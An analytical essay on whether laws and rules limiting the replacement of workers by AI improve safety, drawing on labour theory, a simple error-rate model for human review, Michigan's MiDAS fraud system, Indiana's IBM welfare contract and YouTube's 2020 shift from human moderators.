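# Do restrictions on replacing people make AI deployments safer and better aligned?

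## What it means to restrict replacement, and how to tell whether it helps

Replacement restrictions are laws, contracts, court rulings and staffing rules that limit an employer's freedom to give people's work to an AI system or an outside contractor. Unions defend them mainly as protection for workers. Some supporters argue that they also reduce harm to the public, because keeping people in place means someone competent is there to notice the AI's mistakes. The evidence for that claim is mixed.

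Suppose a pharmacy chain uses software to read each prescription and either approve it or hold it because of a dangerous dose or combination of drugs. In many countries the law also requires a pharmacist to check the prescription before anyone hands over the medicine, so the chain cannot run its shops on software alone. Under the same law, a pharmacist may catch an unsafe dose for a child that the software approved, click "approve" four hundred times a day without reading, or hold back a good prescription out of misplaced caution.

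The question has become pressing because employers are replacing people with AI. They cited AI as a reason for 142,393 US job cuts between January and November 2026, compared with 54,694 by the same point in 2025, according to figures from the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

### Exit, and the rules that limit it

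Exit means an employer's ability to stop relying on a group of workers by automating or outsourcing their work. Restrictions on exit take several forms.

A displacement ban protects a job or its duties, whether or not the worker looks at AI output. California's governor signed two such bills in 2026. According to Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), one prevents administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI, and the other requires public school employees and contractors to be human. New York has a statute of this kind for public employees. Courts can produce a similar result. Chinese labour law permits layoffs only in circumstances beyond a firm's control, and an appellate court in Hangzhou ruled that adopting AI is not such a circumstance, according to TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs*.

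A reserved decision is one that the law requires a person, often a licensed one, to make. The pharmacist's check is an example, and another of California's new laws keeps licensed health workers as the decision makers in clinical settings. A staffing minimum sets how many people must be present or take part, such as two pilots in a cockpit or two radiologists reading each mammogram. A duty to consult requires the employer to inform workers' representatives or negotiate with them before it changes the work. Under some rules, the employer may still go ahead afterwards.

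Each of these restrictions has a different gap. Reserving a decision for a person doesn't protect any particular employee, since the pharmacy chain could send the checks to a remote contractor who clears prescriptions for fifty shops. A displacement ban keeps the employee in the job, but all of the AI's output may still go unread. Disclosure laws are weaker than any of these, since the employer can still replace anyone. New York has asked employers since early 2025 whether AI is behind their layoffs, and TechTarget found that none had yet said yes. According to TechTarget, the most likely explanation is that employers can always cite some other reason. Any ban that depends on the employer's motive would have the same problem.

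Many recent US bills rely on a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a decision that software informs or proposes. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts these bills into four types. The least demanding is *simple human review*. A 2025 Virginia law requires only that AI not make critical criminal justice decisions without some human involvement, and a Kentucky law from the same year makes review depend on the level of risk. Under some bills, a business no longer has to disclose its use of AI once any person has reviewed the document, so even a cursory glance is enough to avoid disclosure.

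*Worker-in-command* bills give the worker authority over the tool. The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let health workers override a clinical support system when they judge it best for the patient. An early draft of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have gone further by barring performance metrics that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations.

Bills that *enhance the weight of worker evaluation* require reviewers to gather independent evidence. Khan's example, California's SB 947, has since become law. An employer that relies primarily on AI output to fire or discipline someone must now have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other material, such as personnel files and peer reviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Bills that *protect essential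 functions, tasks and decisions* bar employers from giving certain work to software at all. An Illinois nursing bill lists triage, care plans and discharge decisions, among other tasks, and a 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

Of the four, only the protected tasks clearly restrict replacement. A simple review requirement would let an employer cut a department of fifty to one person who reviews all the work. SB 947 keeps a human reviewer in the firing decision, but its reported terms do not stop a firm from firing people because software can now do their work.

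### Why an employer who cannot leave may listen

The argument for restricting replacement starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People dissatisfied with a firm or an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Where leaving is easy, fewer people complain, and the organisation loses the information in their complaints. Hirschman was writing about customers and members, but the case for restrictions extends his idea to employers, who exit by replacing their workers. A pharmacy chain that can replace its pharmacists next year has little reason to listen when they complain that the software misreads children's doses. It has more reason to listen if it must keep them, because it pays for every hour they spend working around the fault.

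The reversal extends Hirschman's argument, but the original argument complicates it. *Taking voice seriously* argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members when those members can leave easily and when they can't leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. By that reasoning, a pharmacy chain will listen to a pharmacist with scarce skills even without a statute, because it fears a resignation.

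A second strand comes from the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who argued in *Beneficial Constraints* (1997) that an economy can perform better when institutions stop firms from doing what they would prefer, or force them to do what they would rather not. His clearest case is dismissal. In *German Capitalism* (1996), he wrote that German rules against shedding workers made labour a more fixed cost, closer to a machine the firm already owns, and so encouraged employers to spend on skills. Estevez Abe and Iversen (2001) make a matching argument about workers, who they say will risk learning skills useful to a single employer only when they have some insurance that their job or income is secure. Knowing the particular ways one company's AI system goes wrong is a skill of this kind.

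The mechanism works only if the constraint holds. *Diversified Quality Production 2.0* (Baccaro, Doellgast and colleagues, 2018) describes how German manufacturers escaped it from the 1990s by outsourcing services and moving labour-intensive stages to eastern Europe. Only about 40% of manufacturers offshored anything, but the effect spread more widely because a credible threat to do so was enough to win concessions from workers. A rule that employers expect to evade or outlast may therefore produce little of the investment that Streeck had in mind.

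The sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued that economic performance rises with constraint up to a point and then falls, because too little constraint allows opportunism and mistrust, while too much keeps firms from adapting. Wright (2004), in *Beneficial constraints*, added that the peak comes at a lower level of constraint for owners than for everyone else, because owners count profits and leave out things like job security and harm to consumers. If so, employers would oppose some restrictions that benefit the public, and their opposition is weak evidence about safety in either direction. Streeck and Wright were writing about economic performance, so applying their reasoning to the error rates of AI deployments is a conjecture that needs its own evidence.

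The broadest version of the argument concerns whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system, whether an AI, an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. People keep economies and states aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because these institutions need them. For example, a state that depends on its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has reason to educate them and keep their consent. If AI supplies the labour, institutions need people less and strikes lose force. Institutions could then drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the damage to begin early, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop building human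 skills in tasks they expect machines to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that legal limits such as mandatory human oversight will serve "mostly as stopgaps". Such rules give up some of the value AI could produce, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get round them. Countries without the rules may also outgrow countries that have them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the scenario itself. It criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, which it says share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. Comparing two benefit offices could not settle that dispute, but it can test the narrower claim that an organisation that still needs its staff finds and fixes more of its errors.

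### Why a required reviewer may not help

Ben Green makes the most developed case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it. He then compared what these policies expect of people with research on what people do.

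The match was poor. People show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. London police officers working with live facial recognition judged its identifications correct at three times the true rate. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning can increase trust in bad recommendations, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green attributes part of the difficulty to the job itself. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

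The more damaging objection is that a nominal reviewer can make everyone else less cautious. Officials may approve a faulty system because they trust a safeguard that does not work, which Green calls "a false sense of security". The workers who use the system then take the blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it, although the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96%. Khan uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, "moral crumple zone", because the worker absorbs responsibility for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

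Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. He would have agencies show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the system, and then put that evidence to public review. He sees promise in some designs, such as asking reviewers to commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He acknowledges contrary evidence from a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His critique is aimed at rules that require review, so it has much less force against a displacement ban under which people keep doing the work themselves.

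Streeck and Green could both be right, because Streeck describes what employers do over years with staff they cannot dismiss, while Green describes what a person can do in the minute after a recommendation appears on a screen. For AI, the important question is whether years of investment in skills, time and authority help people respond better to that recommendation.

### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

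Judging a restriction requires looking at the whole deployment, meaning the AI system and the people and procedures around it. A deployment is safer if it makes fewer harmful errors, and aligned if its results match its lawful purpose, which may differ from what its operator wants. For example, software that rejects valid insurance claims may be working as the insurer configured it. Safety and alignment also depend on whether anyone notices and corrects mistakes, since an error reversed on appeal within a week does less harm than one that stands for years.

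The first of these, the error rate, allows some simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. A reviewer, someone who can accept, change or reject each output before it takes effect, corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and turns a share *o* of the correct ones into errors (the false override rate). Two kinds of error are left after review: AI mistakes that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), and mistakes that the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*o*. The error rate after review is therefore

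*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*. Subtracting *e* from both sides leaves the requirement that *ed* be larger than (1 − *e*)*o*, or, rearranged,

*d*/*o* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It climbs steeply as the AI improves, so a better system needs a far more discriminating reviewer. Suppose the pharmacist catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions, so that *d*/*o* is 30. Over 10,000 prescriptions, two versions of the software give these results:

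| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI errors the pharmacist misses | 400 | 40 |
| New errors the pharmacist introduces | 180 | 198 |
| Errors with review | 580 | 238 |
| *d*/*o* needed to break even | 9 | 99 |

The same pharmacist, working with the same care, prevents 420 errors in one shop and adds 138 in the other. The break-even point for this pharmacist is an AI error rate of about 3.2%. A rule that helped when a legislature passed it could therefore start to do harm as the software improves, even if everyone works as carefully as before. A reviewer who approves outputs without examining them has *d* and *o* both at zero and doesn't change the error rate, so the employer pays a salary and gains only someone to blame.

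The model makes the strong assumptions that every outcome is either right or wrong and that all errors count equally. But in a pharmacy, letting through a fatal dose is much worse than delaying a harmless prescription. If the software's errors are on average *k* times as harmful as the ones the pharmacist introduces, the required ratio falls to (1 − *e*)/*e* divided by *k*. In the shop with the better software, review reduces total harm once *k* exceeds 3.3, even though it more than doubles the number of errors.

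The model also holds *d* and *o* fixed, but in practice they change. A reviewer who meets one error in a hundred cases may stop looking for errors, which lowers *d* just as the threshold rises. Heavy workloads and lost practice could also lower *d*, while better training or more time per case could raise it. Restrictions on exit affect the arithmetic mainly through such changes, because a rule that someone must be present doesn't by itself determine *d* or *o*. A restriction can also lower *e* if staff who expect to stay report faults and the employer has them repaired. Where a displacement ban keeps people doing the work without AI, *e* should be compared with their own error rate.

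The example so far has the pharmacist check everything. Suppose instead that the better software flags its 500 least certain decisions, and that these contain half of its 100 errors. The error rate among the flagged decisions is 10%, so the pharmacist is useful again, and total errors fall from 100 to 79. The gain depends on how well the software's uncertainty predicts its errors, which varies a good deal between systems. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Although two of the systems were almost equally accurate when working alone (72.8% and 72.5%), one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases to reach a reliability target of 76%, while the other needed 29.6%.

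### Why comparisons mislead

Simply comparing deployments where people had to stay with deployments where they left could mislead, because replacement restrictions aren't assigned at random. Legislatures tend to protect work where mistakes can kill, and such work may have high error rates with or without AI, which would make restrictions look harmful. Restrictions could also look better than they are, because strong unions often win them from large, profitable employers who can afford better software and more training.

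An agency that replaces its caseworkers also typically brings in a new computer system in the same year, and may tighten its rules or close offices. If errors rise, the loss of staff is only one possible cause. Where some staff remain, each may have twice as many cases, so what looks like an effect of automation may be an effect of workload. The software also changes over time. Because the break-even condition depends on the system's error rate, a finding about reviewers working with a system that erred one time in ten does not carry over to a successor that errs one time in a hundred.

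Error counts are also flawed because they depend on people to find the errors. A deployment that has lost its reviewers may record fewer mistakes because nobody is left to record them, and the true number may come out only years later, through appeals or lawsuits. A fair comparison needs a way to check results that does not depend on the staff who might be replaced, such as a later diagnosis or an independent audit of a sample of cases.

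The label "restricted" can be unreliable too. An employer under a ban may cut staff and give another reason, or keep them and ignore them. A study that counts such employers as having kept their people will understate the effect of a restriction that works, though it may measure the effect of passing one fairly accurately. The cleanest design would randomly assign similar sites to keep or replace their staff, with the same software and mix of cases at every site. Experiments like this are rare, and most of the evidence comes from places where several things changed at once.

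## Benefit offices that replaced caseworkers: Michigan and Indiana

Michigan and Indiana both took work away from the caseworkers who handled public benefits, and both gave some of it back within a few years. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let software decide who had committed unemployment fraud. Indiana began moving welfare applications from local offices to IBM's call centres in 2007 and cancelled the contract in 2009. Neither project used the kind of AI sold today. Michigan's software followed fixed rules, and much of Indiana's work went to other people. But both projects left unusually good evidence, because Michigan rechecked more than 60,000 of its fraud findings and Indiana's new system reached only some counties, which left the others for comparison.

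### How a wage report became a fraud finding

Michigan turned to automation when it was short of money. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In 2011 the state hired a software company, FAST Enterprises, to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that the state also laid off many of its staff in favour of computerised processes, but does not say how many.

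Five claimants later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS first compared the wages that employers had paid with what claimants had reported. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, but a claimant's entitlement depends on weekly earnings. The software therefore used a formula called "income spreading" to divide the quarter's total evenly among the weeks, according to an earlier opinion in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*.

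Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,000. Averaged over thirteen weeks, that is about $462 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden income during the seven weeks in which they truthfully reported earning nothing.

The mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which claimants had ten days to answer online or fourteen on paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded by default that they had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software could not establish intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

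MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and had 30 days to appeal. Many people missed the deadline because they never learned of the finding. Some notices went to old addresses, and others to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. After 30 days the software sent a demand for payment. If the claimant didn't pay, the state seized tax refunds and then garnished wages. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to Kohl.

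The agency's records showed one of the five plaintiffs earning exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency concluded that it had overpaid her by $362 a week, asked for $4,706 back and added a penalty of $18,824. She said she had never received the questionnaire, but she admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy. Such cases can make it hard to tell, even years later, which findings were wrong.

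### Whether staff did better than the software

MiDAS handled some cases without a person and passed others to an investigator, and the state later reviewed both groups. In its first results, the state found that 20,965 of the 22,427 findings made by the computer alone, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Kohl and others apply the 93% to all of the system's findings, but the share is lower in the final totals, which the agency published in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

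| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

These add up to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the findings reviewed. If the first 22,427 cases all belong to the computer-only group, the rest of that group still had a reversal rate of about 74%.

Taken at face value, the table shows that involving a person roughly halved the share of findings that were wrong. Suppose the two groups started out alike, with 85 of every 100 flagged claimants innocent of fraud. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44% while keeping all 15 real cases, staff would have had to clear 73 of the 85 innocent claimants. That is 86% of them, well above the 60% catch rate the previous section assumed for its pharmacist.

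The groups probably differed from the start, though. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described the second group as cases that later included both staff involvement and contact with the claimant. The software made default findings against people who had not replied. Someone who replies can provide a payslip, so contact alone could explain much of the difference, whether staff or software then made the decision.

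It is also unclear which cases belong in which group. An agency witness attributed one plaintiff's fraud findings to a human examiner, but the log showed that an automated process had moved her cases from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency counted many cases like hers as staff decisions, the table makes the staff look worse than they were.

The reasons for reversal are the best evidence of what staff contributed. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. According to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of those reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained information it had lacked, and in 5% there had been no overpayment. The reversals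 that did not come from wage averaging, about 1,900, amount to 13% of the cases reviewed.

So in thousands of cases the agency applied the faulty rule even though a member of staff had been involved. Averaging was agency policy, so the automation bias that Green describes is at most part of the reason. The district court found that employees who decided cases themselves used the same "logic trees" as the software, and these required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to reply. Caseworkers elsewhere have overridden faulty risk scores, but they had the discretion to do so.

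CSG, a consulting firm that helped plan the system, advised Michigan's managers to narrow that discretion further. It recommended averaging wages where better information was missing, and urged the agency to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because the penalty seemed too harsh. CSG wanted the software to propose decisions and an examiner to review them, rather than full automation, but any examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. A person would have reviewed every case, but disagreeing with the software would have taken more work than agreeing, so the catch rate would probably have stayed low.

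In most reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to defraud anyone. Some reversals reflect missing proof rather than proven innocence, because in the averaging cases the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, and employers often didn't. The review covered only penalised claimants who had not appealed. It gives no count of the flagged cases that staff had cleared, or of the real fraud they let through, so nobody can calculate a true catch rate or false override rate from it.

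The Michigan case is moderate evidence that taking people out removes a check, and much stronger evidence that people who must apply a bad rule will repeat its errors. I would read it differently if staff had been free to reject the rule.

### Who stopped it, and what changed

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered the automatic fraud decisions to stop around August 2015 because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. As Hirschman's idea of voice would lead us to expect, people who still worked with the system noticed the fault and reported it, but stopping the decisions took 22 months. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". Kohl relays the software vendor's less flattering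 account, that the agency acted only once newspapers had made the problem too big to ignore. We can't tell from one agency whether staff with more secure jobs would have been listened to sooner.

Since the shut-off, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, and a 2017 settlement made this a formal commitment. According to the agency's summary, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, the state must also make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, obtain wage records that it can match to particular weeks, and not collect money while an appeal is pending. The legislature passed *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which requires additional notice and examination before a fraud finding. The district court noted that Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The legislature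 also cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

So many things changed at once that any later improvement can't be credited to the return of human decision makers alone. The size of any improvement is also unclear, because the agency's final account of the review gives no reversal rate for fraud findings that staff made after August 2015. It does report that judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. That figure isn't comparable with the 85% or the 44%, because it covers every type of appeal, people often bring new facts to a hearing, and some of the decisions may predate the shut-off. Still, it doesn't suggest that the agency had become reliable.

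A court did not approve the state's $20 million settlement with about 3,000 people until January 2024, according to Carr. The agency's supervisors did not pay. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that they were entitled to judgment because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, had good reasons to want change. He called the state's welfare system the worst in America, and analysts had found that its neediest clients made more than two million unnecessary trips to its offices each year, according to the Court of Appeals of Indiana in *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014). His complaint about high error rates was weaker, because Indiana's 2007 error rate in food assistance was only slightly above the national average and was below those of Ohio and Michigan,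 according to Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023).

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and its partners. Clients would apply online or by phone, and the state would move about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees to IBM's private call centres. Local caseworkers had each been responsible for a list of families, whom they met in person and guided through the application. Now workers took tasks from a computerised queue, and clients spoke to a different person every time they called. State employees still made the final decision on who was eligible.

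The new system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Problems began immediately, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. IBM had gone paperless, so clients had to resubmit documents that the old offices held only on paper, and many of those documents then sat unread. The backlog grew from about 11,000 documents in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. A single missing document could end a person's benefits, and the notice did not specify which one. Call centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials early to make their performance look more timely. One woman missed a phone interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She had called to explain, but she still lost her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

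Senior officials were slow to see any of this. In May 2008 the head of the welfare agency told legislators that the state was serving more people, faster, than ever before, and that October one of the agency's directors gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) records both, along with a weakness in the contract that may help explain them. Penalties for inaccurate processing were to apply only once every county had the new system, which never happened, though IBM could lose money for some other failures.

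The expansion stopped in January 2009 with 59 of 92 counties converted. IBM agreed to a corrective plan in July and added staff, but the state concluded that applications were still taking too long. It ended the contract in December 2009 and adopted a hybrid system, which moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave clients more chances to meet a caseworker. After a decade of litigation between the state and IBM, the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) affirmed $125 million in damages to the state.

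### How many people lost benefits

The partial rollout is what makes Indiana more informative than Michigan. Wu and Meyer used administrative records on nearly 3 million people to compare enrolment in the 59 converted counties with enrolment in the others, before and after the change. In simplified form, they estimated

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + *β* × (new system in place) + population controls.

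The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as poverty, and the month effect accounts for statewide shocks, such as the recession. The remaining term, *β*, is the change associated with the new system. The method assumes that enrolment in the two groups of counties would otherwise have moved in parallel, as food assistance enrolment had for the 18 years before the rollout. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which had kept the old system, because no converted county resembled them.

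They studied three programmes: Medicaid; SNAP, which helps poor households buy food; and TANF, which gives cash to poor families with children.

| Change in people enrolled | After one year | Average over three years | Average over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | −24% | −19.0% | −13.2% |
| SNAP | −15% | −10.1% | −7.4% |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2.7% |

The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. When Wu and Meyer accounted for whole regions having converted together, the three-year Medicaid effect was no longer statistically significant, and the other two were significant only at the 10% level.

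The programmes differ mainly in how often people must prove that they still qualify. TANF recipients do so every six months and report changes in income in between, while Medicaid recipients typically do so once a year. To test whether TANF families simply cope less well with paperwork, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been enrolled in all three programmes before the rollout. The pattern was almost the same for this group, with the largest losses where people had to deal with the new system most often. Over three years, their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5%, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing.

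Some of the people who left may not have qualified, so the fall in enrolment doesn't show how many people wrongly lost benefits. Audits provide evidence of this, since the share of Indiana's SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, although the audit data cover the whole state and can't isolate the converted counties. New SNAP recipients in those counties were also poorer than before, so the obstacles had deterred better-off applicants.

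Among people already enrolled, the obstacles had the opposite effect. Those who dropped out of SNAP in the converted counties had incomes 7.9% lower than would otherwise be expected, and 5.1% higher rates of disability. So the new system probably paid fewer people who did not qualify, but cut off more people who did. The second error is much worse for someone with no other way to buy food, so *k* from the previous section is large here.

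The obvious alternative explanations don't account for the result. Indiana had severe floods in 2008, but dropping the 26 worst-hit counties made little difference. Unemployment followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal programme for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2–3%. Wu and Meyer suggest that clients may have missed information that caseworkers used to give them in person.

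### Automation or outsourcing

IBM's contract changed both the technology and the employer, but the rollout helps to separate their effects. According to the Indiana Supreme Court, IBM first had to help process applications in all 92 counties under the state's existing procedures. It then introduced the new system region by region. If the change of employer had harmed service equally everywhere, that harm would not appear in Wu and Meyer's comparison of counties. Their estimates are therefore closer to the effect of the new way of working than to the effect of private employment.

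Comparing Indiana with other states could reveal damage common to all its counties. Wu and Meyer built a "synthetic" Indiana from a weighted mix of other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, and found that the real Indiana had about 10% fewer SNAP cases at the worst point. The converted counties had 48% of the state's caseload, so a 15% loss there would account for only about 7 percentage points of that drop. The other 3 or so might be harm from outsourcing in the other counties. But that gap is small, both estimates are rough, and Indiana's unconverted counties followed much the same path as counties just across the state border.

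When Indiana dropped IBM, it kept IBM's equipment and took over its subcontracts, so private firms stayed involved. The state also brought back local offices and face-to-face meetings, and the enrolment gap kept narrowing. That fits the view that clients needed a caseworker who knew their case more than they needed a public employee. The evidence is weak, though, because enrolment had begun to recover earlier in 2009, when IBM was adding staff under its corrective plan.

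Even the new system's effect came from several changes at once. In the same month, a county could lose its dedicated caseworkers, gain a website, switch to scanned documents and begin sending its calls to poorly trained operators. Good software with enough staff might have done far less harm. The state also expanded IBM's duties eleven times, and one addition, a new health insurance plan, drew far more applications than the state had expected. We cannot tell from any of this what an AI system that reads documents accurately would do in the same role.

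### Rules that reserve the decision for public employees

Both states were already subject to a replacement restriction. Federal rules reserve some benefit decisions for merit employees, who are public employees hired and promoted on ability under civil service standards. The district court in the Michigan case explained that, in unemployment insurance, a merit employee must establish the facts, settle disputed issues and determine eligibility. At the time of the Indiana contract, federal food assistance law also required merit employees to certify households.

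Indiana left the final decision on each case with state employees but moved about two-thirds of its welfare staff to IBM. Most of the harm happened before a case reached the remaining state employees. If a file had no proof of income, they could not easily tell whether the client had failed to send it or it was among 283,000 unread documents. Reserving the final decision for state employees did not protect the interviews, phone calls and help with forms that the decision depended on.

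Michigan broke the rule that an automated system may not make a fraud determination, and a restriction that nobody enforces for two years will not prevent much. When the US Department of Labor told the agency about the rule in September 2015, Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had spent countless hours combing through the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November, more than two years after the agency had switched the feature on and three months after it had switched it off.

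The rule applies to AI regardless of how the software works. In the Michigan suit, the companies argued that MiDAS used no artificial intelligence, and the court replied that this missed the point because the claimants were complaining about rigid rules and a lack of fair process. According to Kohl, Department of Labor guidance from November 2023 prevents states from letting such systems make determinations without human review. On the same reasoning, a state using a language model in 2025 or 2026 could have it sort documents, summarise a file or draft questions for an employer, but a merit employee would still have to decide the claim.

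Like other rules that reserve a decision for a person, this one leaves the rest of the job unprotected, unlike New York's ban on displacing public employees with AI. A state could even comply by using employees who must follow the same decision tree as the software, as Michigan's examiners did.

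## Content moderators: what happened when reviewers were sent home or laid off

Federal rules reserved Michigan's and Indiana's benefit decisions for public employees, but no comparable rule covers the people who check videos for social media platforms in Germany. In August 2025, Berlin's city government told a legislator who had asked about layoffs at TikTok that platforms can generally choose how they moderate content and who does it (*Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok*, Wapler, 2025). Germany's media regulators think a person should always decide whether material is illegal, but the law doesn't require it.

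Platforms are therefore free to give this work to software. YouTube did so hurriedly in 2020, when the pandemic kept its reviewers at home, and reversed the decision within months. TikTok has been doing so deliberately in Europe since 2025.

### How classifiers and moderators divide the work

A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a video is to break a rule, such as a ban on violent extremism. A platform might automatically remove videos with very high scores, send less certain cases to a human moderator and leave the rest up. This system can mistakenly remove a harmless video or leave a harmful one up. TikTok's policy director, Alistair Law, told British MPs that software scans each video at upload and again once its views pass certain thresholds, and refers some videos to people (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful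 algorithms inquiry*, 2026).

Moderators' decisions are also a form of human feedback. Each decision labels a video, for example as "allowed" or "extremism", and engineers can train the next classifier on these labels, much as paid raters' judgements help to train language models. Appeals add corrections, because a moderator who restores a video marks its removal as a mistake. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube called human review necessary for training its systems and said that its reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter.

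If software removes a video without human review, the platform learns of a mistake only when the uploader appeals or someone audits the decision. The classifier may therefore keep making the kinds of mistakes that people rarely appeal. This damage could take a long time to appear, because an existing classifier would work much as before until users adopted new slang or found new ways to disguise their posts.

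### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020 YouTube began sending reviewers home and letting software remove more videos without human review. This was close to a natural experiment because the pandemic, rather than better software or a plan to save money, determined the timing.

With fewer reviewers, YouTube had to choose between leaving up more harmful videos and taking down more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 videos. It is confident about 500, of which 480 break the rules, and unsure about the other 500, of which 150 do. Careful reviewers could look at all 1,000 and remove only the 630 that break the rules. Without reviewers, the platform can remove just the 500 confident cases, which takes down 20 harmless videos and leaves 150 harmful ones up, or it can remove all 1,000, which takes down 370 harmless videos.

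YouTube chose to remove more content. It accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety in particular, where it thought missing something would do the most harm. The figures below come from YouTube's transparency reports, as cited in Tubefilter (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

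| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

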